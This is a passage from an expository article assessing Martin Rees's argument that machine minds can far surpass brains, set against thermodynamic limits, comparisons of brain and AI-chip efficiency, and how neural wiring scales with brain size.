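# Post-biological intelligence: whether machine minds can outgrow the limits of organic brains

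## The argument and the terms it uses

Post-biological intelligence is intelligence that runs on something other than living nerve tissue, in practice on computers. Some scientists expect it to go much further than human intelligence ever could, because living tissue limits what a brain can do in ways that electronics does not. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, has made this case several times. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, a short essay for the website Edge, Rees (2015) wrote that "chemical and metabolic limits" restrict how large and how powerful a brain made of living tissue can become, and added, "Maybe we're close to these already." He argued that silicon computers face no such limits, so their development could be as dramatic as the evolution of humans from single-celled organisms. In 2023 Rees and the astrophysicist Mario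 Livio repeated the argument almost word for word in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, and used it to suggest what alien intelligence would be like. They added that Darwinian evolution may be near its end, while the evolution of technological intelligence has barely begun.

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power.
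2. Humans may already be close to those limits.
3. Those limits do not apply to computers.
4. So machines will eventually far surpass brains.

Rees stated without hedging that the limits exist and that computers escape them, but he hedged the claim that humans are close to them. Neither essay cites a measurement for any of these claims (the 2023 version uses the phrase "it stands to reason"), so the evidence has to come from other sources.

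The argument also depends more on its claim about computers than on its claim about brains. If machines have their own limit at roughly the human level, the conclusion fails whatever is true of brains. But if human brains are far from their limit and could in principle become twice as capable, machines might still pull ahead, because they change within years and natural selection would need a very long time to improve brains that much. A nearby limit on brains would make the machines' lead permanent, since brains could not catch up later through evolution or genetic engineering.

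The argument also lacks a step connecting its premises about size and processing power to its conclusion about thinking. A warehouse of pocket calculators has plenty of processing power but cannot think. Proponents therefore have to show that more computation increases ability, and by how much.

Rees's claim is about how far intelligence can go and in what material, and he left the timing open. He noted that cautious forecasters expect centuries rather than decades, but said that either is an instant compared with the billions of years ahead. In *AI poses a threat on the scale of the pandemic*, an Independent article published after the release of ChatGPT, Rees (2023) still placed the swamping of human thought in the "far-distant future".

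### Four ceilings

Rees's "no such limits" is most sensibly read to mean that the limits that constrain brains do not constrain computers, and that the limits that do constrain computers lie much higher. A computer is still a physical object that draws power, gives off heat and sends signals no faster than light. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think machines are unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The remaining constraints they list include the energy needed to erase information, the amount of information a finite space can hold, the slow pace of experiments in the real world, and problems that no algorithm can solve. On this reading of Rees, the argument depends on the distance between upper limits on intelligence,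 and four such limits need to be kept apart.

The evolved brain has the lowest limit on ability, called the evolutionary ceiling. Natural selection can only modify the design it already has, and it stops increasing ability when a little more would leave fewer surviving descendants overall, for example because it requires more food or causes more deaths at birth.

Living tissue in general may be able to support much more intelligence than the human brain does. Neurons grown in a tank and fed by a pump would not be limited by the size of the skull or the birth canal, though they would still be limited by the speed at which cells signal. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite a similar point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that even if only biological matter could be intelligent, modified biology might still reach superintelligence.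 It would remain at a disadvantage, because transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

Other limits apply to any physical system, whether its substrate (the material in which a mind or a computation runs) is silicon, neurons or something not yet invented. Most of the constraints that Genewein and colleagues list are of this kind.

Some tasks limit how well any mind can perform, however intelligent it is. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, and nobody can pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery better than chance. A mind far above the human level would have no advantage on such tasks. It is an open question how many of the tasks people care about are like this.

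Evidence about one limit can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. If human brains stopped growing at some point in prehistory, we could infer something about what selection rewarded, but little about what neurons can do. Rees and Livio's wording covers two limits, because "chemical and metabolic" refers to living tissue and the remark about the end of Darwinian evolution refers to the brain as it evolved.

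### What it means to be more intelligent

Rees avoided defining intelligence by saying that his conclusion holds "by any definition of 'thinking'". Testing the argument requires a firmer definition, and success across many kinds of task is a workable one. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formal measure. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of rival definitions, they had collected and examined more than 70 others. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a similar, plainer one, "doing well at a broad range of tasks".

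Breadth matters in this definition. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than human champions, but it counts as a narrow system because it could do nothing else.

The review also quotes a researcher named Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter considered the mention of resources "either superfluous, or wrong". By Wang's definition, a computer that needed a town's electricity to match a person would have a weaker claim to intelligence than the person, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the results. Rees's conclusion is about results, so Legg and Hutter's definition suits it better, and electricity use matters as a possible limit on how far machines can go.

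A superintelligence is a system that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe one that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks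 that other animals cannot.

The guide shows why the difference matters with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the other two, since a fast mind, or a large group of minds, could work out how to build a deeper one. That may be right, but it assumes that extra research effort keeps producing progress. Fisher and Severini cite economic work from 2020 suggesting that research productivity halves roughly every thirteen years.

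Rees's conclusion mixes the three. His claim that machines will swamp the "amount and intensity" of human thinking is about speed and numbers, while his suggestion that they may have insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse is about quality. He took the second idea further in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), suggesting that human science may "hit the buffers" and that we may be as unaware of some crucial phenomena as a monkey is of the nature of stars.

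Faster and more numerous machine minds are fairly easy to picture and measure. The claim about quality is harder to test, partly because people might not be able to follow the examples that would prove it. The animal comparisons (different essays use a mouse, a monkey, a bug and a comb jelly) illustrate the claim but don't support it. Monkeys have no writing or mathematics, and people have used those tools to reach theories that nobody can visualise. Rees himself found it remarkable that brains little changed since the African savannah could make sense of quantum physics. If such brains can do that, it is hard to be confident about where human understanding stops.

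### Brains and computers in plain words

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive messages, and an axon, the fibre that carries messages away. Axons range from a tiny fraction of a centimetre to a metre or more long, according to BrainFacts' *The Neuron*. The message travels along the axon as an electrical impulse until it reaches a synapse, the contact point with the next neuron. There the cell releases chemicals across a tiny gap, according to NINDS, the US government's neurological institute. Both the electrical impulse and the chemical release take time and energy.

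Many axons have a wrapping called myelin, which speeds up impulses. Merck Manuals' *Overview of the Nervous System* explains that white matter consists mainly of these wrapped axons, while grey matter contains the cell bodies and dendrites. White matter is roughly the brain's long-distance cabling. A larger brain needs more white matter, and its signals have further to travel.

Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain run from 61 to 99 billion. The usual figure is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the studies behind it and concluded that nobody can properly justify so exact a number. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because comparisons between brains and machines usually deal in orders of magnitude, and Goriely's whole range spans less than one. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor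 of a million.

In computing, the basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Engineers count the FLOPs that go into training an AI system. Neurons do not perform FLOPs, so any figure for the brain's power in FLOPs is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job. That estimate depends heavily on how much of the neuron's detail the estimator thinks matters.

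Raw FLOPs leave out improvements in software. A new method that reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic has the same effect as tripling the number of machines. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that every factor is uncertain, so the product is more uncertain still. Effective compute also doesn't measure how much ability the added resources produce.

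### Earlier versions

The idea is much older than the digital computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He compared the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and proposed destroying every machine at once. A century later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought computers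 might signal a million times faster than the brain, and he judged it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the subject its vocabulary in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described a "postbiological" world in which culture evolves "independently of human biology and its limitations". Moravec (1998) later wrote that the book had forecast humanlike performance from ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. Butler argued from the pace of machine progress and Good from self-improvement, and neither argument requires brains to be near a limit, whereas Rees's argument centres on that limit.

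### Which evidence bears on which premise

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes of this kind depend on questions that science cannot settle, including whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether technological growth will continue. They may be right about Rees's argument as a whole, but several of its parts can be tested by calculation or measurement.

The claim that brains have limits rests on calculations from physics of the minimum energy and time that computation needs, and on measurements of how much energy real neurons use, how fast they signal and how noisy they are. Evidence on whether humans are near those limits comes from fossil skulls, the genetics of cognitive ability and attempts at enhancement. Testing the claim that computers escape the brain's limits requires comparing the two designs feature by feature. The claim also raises the philosophical question of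 whether intelligence depends on living tissue, since the comparison would be irrelevant if it did.

The conclusion that machines will far surpass brains draws on the widest range of evidence. Training experiments test the argument's missing step, that more computation produces more ability. Performance records show which tasks machines already do better than people, and by how much. Data on chips, power and investment indicate how much growth remains. Mathematics identifies problems that would stay hard for any mind. Astronomy offers the most indirect check. If thinking beings generally give way to long-lived machines, this may have happened around older stars, and a search might find traces of it.

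## How close the brain comes to the physical limits of computation

Rees's first premise, that organic brains have limits, can be judged against the least energy and time that physics allows for a computation in any material. If the brain already ran close to those minimums, machines could do little more than a brain on the same power, but better designs are at least possible if it runs far above them.

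### Limits on any computer

The best-known limit concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0, so the computer has fewer possible states. Entropy, which measures the number of possible states, cannot fall overall, so the surroundings must gain the entropy the computer lost, which they do as heat. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), described temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The limit is about 3 ×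 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature, and about a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to reverse every step would erase almost nothing, so in principle it could use less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation. Engineers call this reversible computing. Neither brains nor the computers in general use work this way.

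Physics also limits speed and memory. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews these limits for computers of any size, including those as large as a planet or larger. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to pass through at most 2E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. In the 1960s, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann proposed a similar bound of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter. Under the Bekenstein bound, a region with a radius of R metres that contains M kilograms can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits, which is a few times 10⁴² for an object like a brain.

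Neither bound limits brains or chips in practice, because a computer could reach them only by using its entire mass-energy for computation. Sandberg noted that a molecular computer would start to break up well before reaching either bound, because above about 10¹⁵ switches a second the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a trillionth of that rate.

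Heat usually becomes a problem even sooner. Sandberg imagined a molecular computer that holds 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre and switches each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. Even at the Landauer limit, it would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. Large machines are harder to cool than small ones, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius while its surface area grows only with the square. For a solid ball that cools by radiation alone and must stay below 1,000 kelvin, Sandberg's formula gives a maximum radius of 170 kilometres divided by the heat output in watts per cubic metre. Brain tissue gives off roughly 14,000 watts per cubic metre, so a ball with the same output could have a radius of up to about 12 metres. Pumped coolant and large radiators would allow a much bigger machine.

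The speed of light makes designers trade size against speed. Sandberg expressed this as a ratio, S:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time for one step)

The ratio S is the number of steps each part of a machine can take while a signal crosses the whole machine. The brain is about 0.1 metres long, its fastest signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step, so its S is about 1. For a 1999 microprocessor, S was a hundredth or less. A machine with a high S can still work, but its distant parts have to wait for one another, which slows any task that needs the whole machine.

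A human mind acts as a whole within a few hundred milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could be 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays slowed it. If its signals travelled only as fast as those in the fastest axons, the limit would be about ten metres. A mind with light-speed signals that thought a million times faster than a person would have to fit within 30 metres. The faster a mind thinks, therefore, the smaller it must be to act as a whole. Sandberg suggested a partial way round this limit, which he thought the brain already uses: small parts handle most of the processing quickly on their own, and slower, higher levels step in only when needed.

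### What 20 watts can pay for

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, at a temperature of 310 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Riedel was very confident that a ceiling of about this size holds. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), accepted it as a first rough bound but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula describes a drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once.

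How much of this allowance the brain uses depends on what counts as an operation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOPs a second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- adding up the arithmetic needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do
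- taking a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaling up
- using the energy budget and the Landauer limit to set an upper bound
- inferring computing capacity from the amount of information that parts of the brain exchange

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on modelling neurons and synapses, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second would be enough. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stressed that these were back-of-the-envelope figures. They also estimate how much computation would be enough, and the minimum needed may be much lower.

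A FLOP can take more than one bit erasure, since multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases up to 16 bits. At 16 bits each, 10¹⁵ multiplications a second need about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ erasures, and the brain's 20 watts could power about 400,000 times as many. Carlsmith's full range moves that figure by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so on his numbers the brain uses at least a few thousand times the energy the arithmetic strictly requires.

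Counting chemical events instead gives a much higher estimate of the brain's operations per second. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, counted every release or binding of a transmitter molecule at a synapse and arrived at about 10¹⁹ operations a second. When they counted only the information in the impulses that neurons send, they got a few trillion. Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), proposed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works right at the Landauer limit. They treated the movement of a single proton inside an ion channel, a tiny gate in a neuron's membrane, as one logical operation, and reported 1.2 × 10²¹ of these a second. But you get almost exactly the same number by taking the cortex's 4.4 watts, subtracting the power needed to keep resting cells alive, and dividing by kT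 ln 2. That calculation gives the most the cortex could do if every operation were perfectly efficient, so the figure can't be evidence that they are.

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | How many times higher the 20-watt ceiling is |
|---|---|---|
| Information in neurons' impulses (Lloyd and Reilly) | a few × 10¹² | about 10⁹ |
| FLOPs probably enough to match the brain (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | about 10⁷ |
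| Firings of neurons or synapses (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ | about 10⁴ to 10⁷ |
| Transmitter molecules released or bound (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10¹⁹ | about 700 |
| Proton movements in the cortex (Georgiev and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 6 |

The figures near the top of the table are more relevant to Rees's argument, because a machine that replaced a brain would have to reproduce the results of its signalling but not the movement of each molecule. Riedel and Wolpert both thought that the brain's useful computation falls far short of the physical limit. Riedel pointed out that much of the brain's energy goes on keeping cells alive, and that living things sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Wolpert added that a neuron needs very complicated machinery to send one bit along an axon. But he had co-written a paper showing that ribosomes,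 the structures that assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound. He expected neurons to be much less efficient, but said he didn't know.

### Where the cortex spends its energy

*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) examines why neurons use so much more energy than the Landauer limit. It starts with a simplified neuron that has to raise its voltage by 16 millivolts before it fires. Charging the membrane that far takes about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each impulse carries 6 bits, each bit takes about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than ten million times the Landauer limit. Inhibitory inputs and leaking charge raise the actual energy use about another hundredfold.

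Levy and colleagues attributed 99.998% of this energy to communication inside the cell. They assumed that about 5,000 inputs together produce the 16-millivolt rise, so each contributes around 3 microvolts. Random thermal noise on the membrane is about 3.8 microvolts, so an average input is barely large enough to register by the time it reaches the place where the impulse starts. They proposed that the last step before firing, when the final few inputs open the channels that start the impulse, uses close to kT ln 2 of energy per bit. This hypothesis concerns a tiny share of the neuron's energy, and it depends on inputs adding up in a simple way, an assumption they called contentious.

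Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, extended the accounting to the whole cortex. They defined computation so that they could ask which arrangement yields the most bits per joule. They then classified the processes that consume ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, as either computation or communication, which includes the impulses that travel along axons. Computation came to 0.2 watts and long-distance communication to more than 20 times as much. The 2021 version in PNAS revised the figures to 0.1 watts for computation and 35 times as much, or about 3.5 watts, for communication. These numbers are much smaller than the whole brain's 20 watts partly because they cover only the cortex, and partly because cells can use less than half of the energy in the glucose they burn.

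Even without the energy it spends on communication, the brain uses far more than the physical minimum. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation falls short of the best possible bits per joule by a factor of about 10⁸. Figures in their preprint allow a rough check. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, each computing about 7 bits a second by the preprint's estimate. At 0.2 watts, each bit takes about 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, several hundred million times the Landauer limit. Levy and Calvert still described this energy use as optimal, but they meant optimal for cells that must also spend energy on communication. Thinner axons would use less energy, but noise limits how thin an axon can be.

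### The dispute over erasure, synapses and wiring

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, thinks comparisons with the bare Landauer limit are misleading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had said that the brain falls about six orders of magnitude short of the limit. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell put the shortfall at about one order of magnitude for a machine of the brain's size, after allowing for three overheads that he thought no practical computer could avoid. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed all three in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

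**Reliable erasure.** Cannell argued that a switch working at the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), is wrong about half the time. An error rate of 1% takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and the reliability that a computer needs takes about 1 electronvolt, which raises the minimum fiftyfold. DaemonicSigil replied that a machine needs that much energy to hold a bit securely but can recover most of it when it erases the bit, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Sandberg's paper supports this, since he found that correcting an error takes only kT ln 2 however securely the machine stores its bits. Cannell answered that brains and conventional chips lose all of the energy.

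A synapse is an analogue device that in effect multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, using amounts of charge instead of digits. These amounts are noisy, so precision requires many charged particles. Cannell calculated that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, which is close to estimates of the number of ions that cross the membrane when a synapse fires. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. DaemonicSigil replied that no law of physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. By Cannell's figures, one analogue multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas the minimum for a digital one is under 0.32. Cannell objected that the digital figure leaves out the wiring inside the multiplier.

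Cannell estimated the energy needed to send a bit along a wire by treating the wire as a row of molecule-sized cells, each of which uses as much energy to pass the bit on as it would take to erase it. This gives about 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, which he found to be close to measured losses on chips, and about 1 watt for all the brain's fibres. But moving a bit doesn't erase it. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light signals and superconducting wires can also avoid this loss, but Cannell considered light too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future.

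A prize contest announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) prompted a further objection. One commenter pointed out that a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and that each movement is irreversible. The commenter therefore doubted that the process could be within a factor of ten, or even a thousand, of the physical minimum. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning. The commenter did not think this explained why the job needs so many molecules. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that the organiser gave prizes to DaemonicSigil and three others for new technical arguments. The organiser had said beforehand that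 the prize would not decide who was right.

Cannell has agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation", which resolves much of the disagreement. He may be right that a ten-watt machine with analogue synapses and lossy wires could not do much better than a brain, but that claim covers only one family of designs. DaemonicSigil is right that thermodynamics allows others, and Cannell concedes that reversible machines could eventually be more efficient.

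It is unclear whether anyone could build such machines, and Riedel and Wolpert disagree. Wolpert considers reversible computing a dead end because a computer that records every step must erase the record before it can be used again, which cancels the energy saving. Riedel thinks this objection fails for most interesting computations. A known method avoids nearly all of the erasures by copying out the answer and then running the steps backwards, which clears the working memory. The computer then has to erase only its inputs and outputs, usually a small part of the total, and it runs perhaps two or three times slower. Riedel's argument seems stronger in principle, but by his own account reversible logic would not yet be worthwhile, because today's computers waste thousands of kT on each operation for other reasons.

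### Brains and AI chips

Present chips are also far from the limit. Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above it. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws up to 1,000 watts and performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, according to the company's specifications. Each operation therefore uses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

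If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second on 20 watts, it gets about 22 times as much computation from each joule as the B200 does. This ratio depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹⁷ the brain would be about 2,200 times as efficient as the chip, and at 10¹³ the chip would be four or five times as efficient as the brain. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers may be true, but nobody knows the brain's computing speed to within a factor of a hundred. A comment on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argues that FLOPs and synaptic operations are not comparable at all, since FLOPs describe the performance of a whole system.

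Chips also spend only a small part of their energy on arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. The brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel long distances. Cannell estimates that this makes the brain about 10,000 times more energy-efficient than a chip that fetches every connection strength from a separate memory at each step.

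Designers reduce this energy use by having the chip use each number many times after fetching it. Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. Around 700 B200s would have enough memory for a network of that size. Together they would draw 700 kilowatts, as much as 35,000 brains, but they could run hundreds of copies of the network at once. Cannell did the same calculation for 2021 chips and got about 1 kilowatt per copy, assuming software that did not yet exist.

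Comparing the brain's 20 watts with the power draw of a data centre is misleading, partly because a data centre serves huge numbers of people at the same time. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as ten million brains or more, but a fair comparison would divide that power by the number of tasks under way. Some of the power also goes into training, which takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train and needs about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. People need training too, and each new person has to start again. Over 20 years of growing up, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and the body that keeps it alive uses about five times as much. The brain's 20 watts also leave out the energy used to grow, cook and transport food, whereas a data centre's electricity use includes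 its cooling.

### Efficient but short of power

What a mind can achieve depends on how much energy it gets as well as on its efficiency, which is the work it does per joule. Cannell calculated that a network like the brain could run a thousand times faster on about 10 kilowatts, or a million times faster on about 10 megawatts. In his account, brains are slow because, with power fixed at 10 watts, a huge memory run slowly worked better than a faster design. A machine with more power could have both a huge memory and high speed.

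Ten megawatts inside a skull would make it hotter than the surface of the sun. Sandberg's reasoning allows a mind a million times faster than ours to be at most 30 metres across. In a building that size, the heat would be manageable, though the longer connections would use more energy unless they carried light. Cost is unlikely to prevent this kind of trade-off. One participant in the prize discussion remarked that a machine with human-level ability, using a thousand times the brain's power, would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. It would use 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

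The same participant imagined warehouses of living brains in vats, each much larger than a person could carry and cooled with liquid at 1 °C. Nobody knows how to build such a brain, but nothing in the calculations above rules it out, and it would not be limited by how much one body can eat or how much heat that body's blood can remove. The metabolic limits that Rees described are therefore real, and they come mainly from the brain's size, its fuel supply and the speed of its cells. Machines will have to overtake brains mostly by using more power if Cannell is right about efficiency, but they could eventually do it with less power than brains use if his critics are right.

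## What measurements of neurons say about a ceiling on brains

Physics would allow far better brains, so any limit near the human level has to come from neurons themselves. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 survey by the journalist Douglas Fox, looked at the obvious ways to build a more capable brain: add neurons, speed up the axons, add connections, or shrink the parts and pack them more tightly. Neuroscientists have measured or modelled the drawbacks of each.

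### More neurons need even more wiring

Suppose that every unit in a network has its own fibre to every other unit. Each of the U units then sends out U − 1 fibres, so the number of connections is:

C = U(U − 1)

Connecting every unit in a network to every other takes 90 connections for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Hofman used this relationship in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) to show why a large brain cannot be fully connected. A typical neuron in the human cortex receives around 10,000 synapses. Connecting each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons to all the others would take more than a million times as many synapses per neuron.

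A fully connected cortex would also be very slow, because synapses take up space. In such a network, the number of synapses grows with the square of the number of neurons. The network's width, and the time a signal needs to cross it, therefore grow with the two-thirds power of the number of neurons. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005), Wen and Chklovskii assumed that a local circuit can tolerate a delay of about a millisecond, roughly the length of one impulse. A fully connected network reaches that delay at about 10,000 neurons. At the size of the human cortex, the delay would be several seconds.

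Real brains have much sparser wiring. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, and two distant neurons have about a one in a million chance (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003, *Communication in Neuronal Networks*). Wen and Chklovskii estimate that signals cross the human cortex in about 20 milliseconds if each neuron sends only one axon to a distant region. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, found that as brains get bigger, each neuron contacts a smaller share of the others, but the number of steps from one neuron to another stays at about two.

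Even sparse wiring grows faster than the cells it connects, because fibres must be longer in a larger brain. If every cubic centimetre of grey matter sends out the same number of long fibres, their number grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter and their average length grows with its cube root, so white matter should grow with the 4/3 power of grey matter. The measured exponent across 59 mammal species is about 1.23, which means that doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. White matter makes up 6% of the neocortex (the layered sheet that forms most of a mammal's cortex) in hedgehogs and more than 40% in humans. Hofman expects white matter to fill about half the brain in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human volume.

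### Faster axons push the brain apart

Faster signals could make up for longer distances, but an axon of a given type has to be thicker to carry signals faster. In axons without myelin, signal speed rises only with the square root of the diameter. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width makes signals about 40% faster and doubles the energy they use.

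The speed of signals in myelinated axons rises in direct proportion to the axons' diameter, but thicker axons take up more space. In Wen and Chklovskii's simplest model, which counts only the long-distance wiring, doubling the thickness of every axon doubles both the speed of the signals and the width of the brain, so signals take just as long to arrive. The delay in this model depends only on the number of neurons, and it grows with the square root of that number. Thicker axons help somewhat once the model includes grey matter, but only if most of them run outside the grey matter, because thick fibres running through a local circuit push its neurons apart and slow it down. Wen and Chklovskii think this is why brains keep white and grey matter separate.

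Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, got a similar answer by a different method. They calculated that thickening the axons enough to quadruple the brain's volume would make it only about 25% faster. The extra blood vessels needed would cut the gain to about 15%.

Evolution seems to have thickened only a few axons in larger brains. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, cites earlier comparisons of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In those comparisons, many axons were about equally thick across species, and only a few were much thicker in larger brains.

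This helps reconcile two recent statements that seem to conflict. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* (2025) reports that signals take about as long to cross between the hemispheres in rats as in monkeys and humans, although the distances are very different. *Astrocyte-Derived Extracellular Vesicles and the Evolution of Neural Complexity* (2026), a review, states that delays grow with brain size because axons do not thicken in proportion to distance. They could both be right, because electrical recordings tend to pick up the fastest fibres, and a large brain can have a few fibres fast enough to make up for the longer distance even if most are not. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) notes that increasing an axon's diameter and myelin, which speeds up its signals, also sharply raises its energy use, even when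 it isn't carrying a signal.

### More connections take space and energy

Giving each neuron more connections would let signals reach their destination in fewer steps, but synapses don't get smaller or more crowded in larger brains. In *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, Karbowski (2014) compared mammals from mice to humans and found that cortex averages about 5 × 10¹¹ synapses per cubic centimetre, regardless of brain size. At a fixed density, doubling the synapses on each neuron halves the number of neurons that fit in the same space.

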